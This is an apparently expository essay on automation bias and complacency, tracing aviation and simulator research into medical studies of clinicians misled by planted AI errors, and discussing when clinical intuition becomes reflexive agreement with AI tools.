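The participants in the gauge experiments weren't pilots, but Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied aviation more directly, using incident reports and simulators. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites Mosier's analysis of incidents reported to NASA. Of those in which investigators suspected too much reliance on automation, 77% probably involved a failure of vigilance. This figure doesn't measure how often pilots stop watching, because it covers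 only flights on which something had already gone wrong.

Gouraud and colleagues also describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. While the crew was preoccupied with a red warning light, the autopilot switched off without anyone noticing, and the aircraft gradually lost height.

The simulator studies differ on which mistakes are most common. In a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues, participants missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) but never followed a false instruction (a commission error). Two studies by Skitka and colleagues found more commission errors than omission errors. Goddard (2012) compares these findings in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. The results suggest that the balance between the two types of error depends heavily on the task, so hospitals can't assume that error rates from cockpit studies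 apply to them.

Results on accountability are also mixed. In two of the studies Goddard reviewed, holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant. It had no effect in Mosier's 1997 study, although participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

### How attention moves elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined this research into an account based on attention. For example, a hospital doctor might start using an AI tool that summarises patients' records and, for the first month, compare every summary with the record.

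1. The tool performs well. She finds one trivial mistake in 100 summaries, so she expects the next summary to be right.
2. Other work competes for her attention. Each comparison takes four minutes, and patients are waiting. She begins to skip the comparison when the clinic is busy.
3. Skipping it has no visible cost. Most of the summaries she doesn't check are correct. One leaves out a bad reaction to an antibiotic, but the patient doesn't need that antibiotic this year, so she never finds out.
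4. Her trust grows, because as far as she knows the tool has made no mistakes for weeks. She checks less often, even on quiet days.

The gauge experiment included the third step by design. If a participant missed a fault, the software corrected it after ten seconds and gave no sign of the miss.

Eye-tracking studies support the account. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed an automatic system's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. Moving that display to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem. Attention can also drift to thoughts unrelated to any task. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots had more unrelated thoughts when a highly automated aircraft required no action, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight.

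Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias, they concluded, affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They see the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool may never have opened the blood test that contradicted it, even if she seems to have trusted the tool over the evidence.

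Their conclusion about training needs qualifying. *Check the box!*, an article about AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In the same study, participants who had been taught about automation bias and urged to verify the system did better than those who hadn't. Goddard's review found mixed results for training, with clearer benefits against complacency than against automation bias. Training may well reduce both without eliminating either, which would still give hospitals good reason to provide it.

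### Whether watching less is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. They also argued that nobody can watch everything. If a system rarely fails, a sensible person checks it only occasionally and will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that she checked less often.

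A simple calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose that an AI answer has a probability p of being wrong, that a check finds an error with probability d, that an uncaught error costs the equivalent of H minutes, and that the check takes c minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when

p × d × H > c

Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 90% of errors. If the AI is drafting a routine letter, and correcting a mistake later would take an hour, checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes when 10% of letters are wrong. When 2% are wrong, it saves only 1.1 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the doctor should stop checking. But if the answer concerns a drug dose, and she considers a serious overdose as bad as losing 6,000 minutes of work, checking at the 2% error rate is worth 108 minutes. Measuring harm to a patient in minutes is crude, but the example shows that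 it can be careless to stop checking doses at an error rate where it is sensible to stop checking letters.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation. It calculates the best way to divide attention between the tasks and compares this with data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify monitoring it less in that simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

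Defenders of the concept can reasonably reply that complacency need not be inferred from missed errors. Merritt and colleagues accept that this inference is circular, and describe a definition that compares how often people monitor with how often they should. Eye-tracking can measure how often people monitor even when nothing has gone wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey also grant that shifting attention to other tasks may be rational when a system is very reliable. The shift can still delay or prevent the discovery of an error, and a hospital has to plan for that whether or not anyone is to blame.

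Some evidence suggests that people use the freed attention well. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target better when the computer handled another task, though the benefits generally shrank with practice. But they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities the researchers had planted in the automated task.

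In practice, the doctor doesn't know p, which weakens the calculation of when to check. She can estimate p only from the errors she has noticed, and she notices fewer as she checks less.

### A thousand answers

Missing a larger share of a tool's errors doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. In this invented comparison, a doctor uses two AI tools for 1,000 answers each. She checks the less accurate tool's answers closely and the more accurate tool's answers less closely.

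| | 10% wrong, 70% caught | 2% wrong, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 70 | 6 |
| Errors that slip through | 30 | 14 |

With the better tool she is much less vigilant, yet fewer than half as many errors get past her. The number that slip through is

N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of answers, e the share that are wrong and d the share of errors she catches. Even if she checked nothing, the better tool would let only 20 errors through, compared with 30 for the worse one. Any tool with an error rate below 3% would beat the worse tool in this way, with nobody watching at all.

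A smaller improvement could leave patients worse off. If the new tool were wrong 5% of the time and she still caught only 30% of its errors, she would miss 35. She would have to catch at least 40% to do as well as before. If she stayed as watchful with the 2% tool as she was with the 10% tool, she would miss only six errors, eight fewer than when she relaxes.

The doctor can't see most of this table. With the worse tool, she finds 70 errors in 1,000 answers and might estimate its error rate at 7%, not far below the true 10%. With the better tool, she finds six and might estimate 0.6%, less than a third of the true 2%. The better tool deserves more trust than the worse one, but she will probably trust it too much.

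Something similar may have been true of the gauges. Gouraud and colleagues report that people doing all the tasks by hand caught over 70% of the faults. A participant whose computer caught 87.5% could have ignored the gauges completely, and the computer alone would probably still have caught more than people working by hand. A participant whose computer caught 56.25% would have had to catch nearly a third of the faults it missed to reach 70%.

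These sums weight all errors equally. If a better tool stops misspelling drug names but still leaves out kidney warnings, the 14 remaining errors could do more damage than the 30. A hospital switching tools should therefore measure each tool's error rate, the share of errors that staff catch, and the number of serious errors that reach patients.

### The evidence reaches medicine

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) brought this literature into medicine with a systematic review focused on healthcare. According to Goddard's thesis, the search narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 relevant studies, including 30 on healthcare and 26 on aviation. Most of the studies found that people performed better overall with decision support, although it also led them to make new errors.

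Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that compared clinicians who had misleading computer output with clinicians who had none. Three used electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity on which many machines print a suggested diagnosis. The fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in orders for children's drug infusions. Clinicians with the computer's output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

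This is the source of the statement that wrong advice raises the risk of error by 26%. The figure covers only cases in which the computer was wrong, so it doesn't mean that decision support raises errors by 26% overall. If the computer were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the percentages above would imply about 54 errors in those 100 instead of 42. The extra 12 would have to be weighed against whatever the clinicians gained from good advice in the other 900.

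Judging by the comparison group's 42%, these were hard cases that many clinicians would have got wrong even without the computer's advice. Goddard therefore considered it clearer evidence when someone gives a right answer, consults the computer and then changes to a wrong one. Four studies that recorded this found it in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, by Westbrook and colleagues, it happened in 7% of cases, but the share of right answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

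None of this shows that clinicians become less watchful over time. Goddard chose the four pooled studies partly because they measured commission errors, which reflect automation bias more clearly than complacency. Three of the studies also gave clinicians only one task, and Parasuraman's participants had watched the gauges well when they had only one task. More recent experiments have given physicians wrong advice from AI, but those too mostly measure behaviour in one sitting.

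### A paragraph has no alarm

The half-hour limit on watching a still display is probably the part of this research that matters least for reading AI-generated text. A doctor reading a summary isn't waiting for something to happen. She asked for the text, it takes a minute to read, and she can spend longer on it.

Competition from other work affects clinicians in almost the same way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch a tool's errors: the tool has generally been reliable, they have several things to do at once, and they are at the end of a shift. The surgeon looking after the man with the broken hip was working late, outside her field, with a tool that had probably worked well for her before.

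Text differs most from a gauge in how it fails. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes compliance, which is doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for, from reliance, which is taking the lack of an alarm to mean that all is well. The red signals in the Kenyan clinics called for compliance. The surgeon complied with the recommended dose, but she also relied on the paragraph when she took the lack of any warning about kidneys to mean that there was nothing to worry about. Drnec and colleagues explain that people watch a system more closely once they have seen it miss things. Readers seldom see what a summary has missed, so they may never become more watchful.

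Bainbridge wanted automated systems to fail obviously, and a language model does not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable system may go on making confident predictions when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. In the simulation, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the fault. The surgeon could have read her paragraph with full attention and still not have seen that the trials excluded her patient, because she had to look elsewhere to find that out. Researchers who want to measure how watchful a doctor is over text should therefore record how often she opens the source or the patient's record, and pay less attention to where she looks on the page. A hospital could get this from its software logs, and a few months of logs would show whether doctors check less over time.

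The diagnosis that an ECG machine prints above the tracing is probably the closest precedent for an AI-written answer. It is a short text that is usually right, with no signal when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots. They made these mistakes with the evidence on the same sheet of paper, whereas someone reading an AI-generated synthesis usually has to follow a link to reach it, which seems likely to make checking rarer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias worse.

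Errors may also be much rarer in a clinic than in the laboratory. Parasuraman's computer missed two or seven faults every ten minutes, whereas a doctor with a good AI tool might go weeks without encountering a serious mistake. Gouraud and colleagues cite research by Manly and others in which people detected a signal less often when it was rarer. If that holds for reading, doctors' attention may fall further than participants' attention did in the simulator studies.

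The experiments with changing reliability are harder to apply to medicine. Variation kept people alert in the simulation, where the computer regularly missed faults in plain view. An AI tool's reliability also varies from patient to patient, but a doctor who asks mostly ordinary questions sees a long run of right answers. She can learn little from them about how the tool will handle a man with failing kidneys.

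## Accepting or overruling a piece of advice

A doctor has to decide what to do when an AI tool's answer differs from her own. Good tools rarely make serious mistakes, so in most experiments on this decision, researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and record how they respond. The wrong advice has misled clinicians in all of these experiments. It is less clear how often this would happen in a hospital, or whether an AI misleads doctors more than a mistaken colleague would.

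### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

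The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice. Experience clearly helped, though that group had only five people. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for further tests.

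The drop in accuracy from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, and the two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, good suggestions added 20 points and bad ones took away 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, good suggestions added 40 points and bad ones took away 20.

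In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the unchanged number is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune.

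The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made Dratsch's radiologists more trusting. But *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

### Biased models and heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure.

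The clinicians assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, but in the other three the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

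Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have exposed the biased models because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of older patients. Yet they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have been useless or may have undone more than half of the damage, but they didn't undo all of it. The Hospitalist reports that most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. The participants made treatment decisions in their work but didn't specialize in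 reading X-rays. Specialists might have understood the maps better.

### Forty-four physicians and GPT-4o

Neither of these studies involved a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026, *NEJM AI*) reports a randomised trial with GPT-4o, the same model as in the Kenyan trial. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

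Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

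Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to graded the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The published version reports the same diagnostic scores and 14-point difference as the preprint, which is the source of the confidence intervals given here.

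The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the cases with errors were about 40 points lower.

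The two rows of the table are less independent than they look. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's April 2025 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, awarded two points for the most accurate top diagnosis. MedPath's later record awarded 18, compared with one point for each plausible diagnosis or correct finding. The main score therefore depends heavily on whether the top diagnosis was right, and is a weaker measure of the quality of the reasoning behind it. The later record still listed the trial as recruiting, so the researchers probably didn't change the scoring in response to the final results.

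The 20 hours of AI training that everyone in the trial received weren't enough to prevent the harm. Because the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, it can't show how much the training helped.

### Would a colleague have done the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this result automation bias. They argue that wrong information from a human colleague also harms a doctor's reasoning, so the trial doesn't isolate a bias towards machines. The physicians might have done just as badly if a respected consultant had suggested the same wrong diagnoses.

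The trial's design supports their objection, because it had only two groups and both could read advice from GPT-4o. Settling the dispute would require two further comparisons.

One missing comparison is a group of physicians who received no advice. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 14-point gap comes from the benefit of good advice and how much from the harm of bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians have had AI training, so the unaltered advice may well have raised scores. If physicians with no advice had scored 84%, the planted errors would account for almost the whole gap. If they had scored 73%, the flawed advice would not have lowered scores overall.

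Judging from other studies, real harm is likely. Jabbour's clinicians became less accurate than they were unaided, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations also lowered accuracy below the baseline. Neither study shows how large the harm was in Qazi's trial.

The other missing comparison is a group that receives the same wrong advice, word for word, attributed to a colleague. Some physicians should also receive correct advice from each source. These invented results illustrate such a trial, in which physicians with no advice are right 75% of the time.

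| | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 63% | 58% |
| Right advice | 85% | 85% |

Wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy by 12 points when they think it comes from a colleague and by 17 when they think it comes from an AI. Right advice helps equally from either source, so the extra five-point loss would reflect a weakness specific to how physicians judge AI advice. If right advice from the AI had also helped more, the physicians would be giving the AI more weight in general, which would be reasonable if it were right more often than the colleague.

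Jabbour and colleagues came close to this comparison by giving each clinician a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, but only in the ninth and last case, after six with AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to Qazi's trial, reports that warnings beside GPT-5.1's advice raised scores by 7.6 points, but it had no human-advice group either.

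Bad advice is dangerous whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any confident suggestion, but the difference affects what a hospital should do. If doctors defer to any confident suggestion, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem, and phoning a colleague for a second opinion carries some of the same risk.

### Tumour cells and the 25% line

Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, so pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. They do this by eye because counting every cell takes too long. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample with too few tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

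In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with an estimate from an image-analysis program. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

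The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert changed their estimate to the AI's side of 25%. In 38 of these (about 7% of all assisted assessments), the change made a correct judgement wrong, and in the other 29 it made a wrong judgement correct.

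By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates were more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because a large change in an estimate may leave the sequencing decision the same, while a small one may reverse it. If the true value is 45%, moving from 65% to 50% greatly reduces the error but doesn't change the decision. In another case, moving from 24% to 26% can make a correct decision wrong.

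The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so that wrong advice had no correct judgement to overturn. It is therefore lower than the chance that an expert who is right gives in to wrong advice. In the CORA study, for example, physicians abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they were right and CORA was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review and take this as a sign that the bias is similar across specialties. But the rate also depends on how often each tool was wrong, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

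Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common. There were 19 in each set of 280 assessments, with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. But each group had only 19 errors, and they varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Meeting the AI halfway

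Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Researchers who study advice measure the pull with a ratio:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates a sample at 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. If she settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. She has given her own estimate as much weight as the AI's, but her final estimate is still above the 25% threshold, so she sends an unsuitable sample for sequencing.

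Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. Overall, the expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so experts seem to have relied on the AI more when hurried.

Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better answer than either alone, so a weight near one half isn't necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about 50% as rational. They found that the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. However, the experts had no sure way of knowing when it was worse.

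The weight of 0.44 may also be too high, because nobody repeated the task without AI. Estimates by eye vary from day to day. If an expert's first estimate was much too high, her second would probably be lower even if she ignored the AI, and whenever the AI was accurate, she would seem to have moved towards its answer. Chance variation could also account for some of the 38 overturned judgements and the 29 corrections, particularly for samples near 25%. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how many of these changes to expect from chance.

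Studies of weight of advice, which measure how far people move towards the advice they get, offer indirect evidence on the disputed question of whether people give more weight to machines than to colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, a study in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and another in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's. The higher figures for machines fit the idea that people give them extra weight, but the studies used different people and tasks.

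### Why the rates differ

The headline results range from 7% to 80%, largely because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Wrong advice | Own judgement first? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | No | 55% to 80% of ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased model in 3 of 6 cases | Only on other cases | Accuracy 11.3 points below baseline |
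| Qazi and colleagues | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Score 14.0 points lower than with unaltered advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of images | Yes, two weeks earlier | 7% of all judgements changed from right to wrong |

These experiments included a far higher share of wrong advice than a hospital would accept from a real tool. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62% of the 40 test cases. If they had responded the same way to a tool that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would have been right in about 77%. Similarly, a loss of 28 points on each flawed case in Qazi's trial would lower the average score by only 1.4 points if one case in 20 were flawed. However, doctors may be less watchful when errors are that rare.

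Task difficulty can affect both how readily people defer to AI and how much harm bad advice does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more when an AI's output was harder to verify. A pathologist can't look up the true percentage of tumour cells, whereas a physician can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's test results. But bad advice has less room to do harm on a difficult case, because doctors are more likely to be wrong without it, as with the skin diseases that Xu's physicians found so hard to name. Planted errors can fall on cases that most doctors would get right. Qazi's probably did, since 90.5% of top diagnoses were correct with unaltered advice. A real tool probably makes more of its errors on cases that doctors also find hard.

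Whether the doctor or the AI answers first may also matter. Xu's physicians deferred less to written explanations when they had answered first, perhaps because they already had a diagnosis to compare with the AI's. The experts in the pathology study also answered first, but so long before that they may have forgotten their answers. The AI's number was probably as likely to influence them as if they had never judged the image.

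Expertise reduces reliance on AI in most of these studies. In the pathology study, reliance was scored from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. An expert with more than 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this protects experts from bad advice but may lead them to ignore good advice.

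Doctors in real clinics may behave differently again. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot, PreA, before the consultation with notes by doctors whose patients hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but it doesn't show how those doctors would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

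### Signs of agreement and signs of deference

A clinician can give the same answer as the AI without having deferred to it. In a simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A resident who would have made the same mistake alone would also count as biased. To tell whether she deferred to the AI, a clinician has to look at what she did between reading its advice and accepting it.

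*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded the reasons residents gave for revising their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they cited noticing a finding they had missed about as often as trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

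The best sign of reasoned agreement is that the clinician can name a fact about the patient that persuaded her and would still persuade her without the AI's answer. For example, a radiologist might look at the image again and see a cluster of calcium specks. She should also be able to explain what was wrong with her first answer. If she can only repeat the AI's explanation, she is probably deferring to it.

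Confidence is a poor guide to whether to accept the AI's advice. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the AI's help, and those who felt more confident with it also relied on it more. They may have felt more confident because they agreed with the AI, rather than agreeing because they were confident. Settling on a number between one's own estimate and the AI's is also a reason for caution. A pathologist who raises her estimate from 20% to 30% should be able to point to tumour cells she overlooked the first time.

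A doctor can imagine that a colleague gave her the same advice. If she would ask the colleague a question before agreeing, she should find the answer to it before accepting the AI's advice.

Overruling the AI also needs a reason. If a pathologist keeps her estimate of 20% because she has recounted the cells in one corner of the image, she has made a judgement. If she keeps it because the program "always reads high", she is relying on a claim about its past errors, and she should know how many of its estimates she has checked.

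## Noticing when clinical intuition has become routine agreement

An experienced doctor often accepts or rejects an AI tool's advice within seconds, and she may be right to, because she can compare it with hundreds of patients she has seen with the same complaint. But a doctor who has stopped thinking about the advice accepts it just as quickly. Automatism is the habit of consulting a tool and accepting its answer without forming one's own judgement. It goes further than complacency, because a complacent doctor may still have her own diagnosis but fail to check the tool's.

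### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals can rely on their intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating intuitive errors, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory.

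They concluded that intuition becomes reliable only if the environment has regular patterns and people can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

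Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but doctors get good feedback on only some of their work. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, but a general practitioner who misses an early cancer may not hear about it for a year. The same doctor can therefore have excellent intuition for one task and poor intuition for another.

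Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A doctor who uses AI could face a milder version of this problem. If she accepts a tool's wrong diagnosis of asthma and enters it in the record, the tool could list asthma when it summarises the record a year later, and the diagnosis would appear to be confirmed.

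A doctor with excellent intuition about patients may still have little sense of when the AI tool is wrong, because she seldom learns which of its answers were errors. Developers also replace models often, so what she has learned about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next.

A doctor can't tell from her confidence which kind of intuition she is using. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people too confident. An AI answer that restates a doctor's first impression in better prose may have this effect.

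### How analysis checks a first impression

*A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) describes how fast recognition and slow analysis work together. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites studies of fast recognition in which radiologists detected abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second.

Doctors use analysis for cases they don't recognise, but also to check their first impression of cases they do, and sometimes to override it. A rash may look like shingles at first glance, but shingles normally stays on one side of the body, in the strip of skin that a single nerve supplies. If the rash crosses the midline, the doctor should reconsider. Doctors can also let intuition override analysis, as when they know a well-tested rule for estimating the risk of a blood clot in the lung but ignore it because of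 a feeling about the patient.

Monitoring takes effort, and Croskerry lists inattention, distraction, fatigue and "cognitive indolence" among the things that weaken it. Croskerry also cites evidence that tiredness and lack of sleep can raise the rate of diagnostic errors fivefold. First impressions are least reliable when a disease looks unusual. In a large study of heart attacks and related conditions, the error rate was ten times as high for patients without chest pain.

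In Croskerry's model, repeated analysis eventually turns into recognition. A shingles rash means nothing to a student who has never seen one, but after enough cases the diagnosis becomes a reflex. Doctors acquire expertise this way, but a doctor who reads and accepts AI answers 50 times a week could also acquire the habit of accepting them by reflex.

AI could also strengthen a doctor's check on her own intuition. Croskerry compares stepping back to reflect on a case with the monitoring that happens when a doctor uses decision support. A tool that she consults after reaching her own diagnosis may show her an objection she is too tired to think of. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. If a doctor has never heard of a disease, a tool that names it will help her more than further reflection.

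### Four steps towards automatism

Clinical intuition probably becomes routine agreement in four steps. In this invented example, a general practitioner sees a man with burning chest pain.

| Step | In the clinic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool answers before she has formed an impression, or confirms it at once | She types "burning chest pain after meals" and reads "acid reflux" | Some, from experiments |
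| She stops looking for contrary evidence | She doesn't ask whether the pain also comes on when he climbs stairs, which would suggest heart disease | Indirect |
| Agreeing saves her time | She finishes the appointment three minutes early | Mixed |
| Consulting and accepting becomes a habit | Six months later, she opens the tool as each patient sits down | Inference |

Xu's physicians deferred less to written explanations when they had answered first, so the order does seem to matter. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that AI can shape what people consider before intuition or analysis begins, for example when a search engine shows an AI summary above its results. They call this layer "System 0". This is a theory, and they don't test it on doctors.

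Evidence for the second step is indirect because most experiments record people's answers, not what they looked for before answering. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have searched for contrary evidence and found none.

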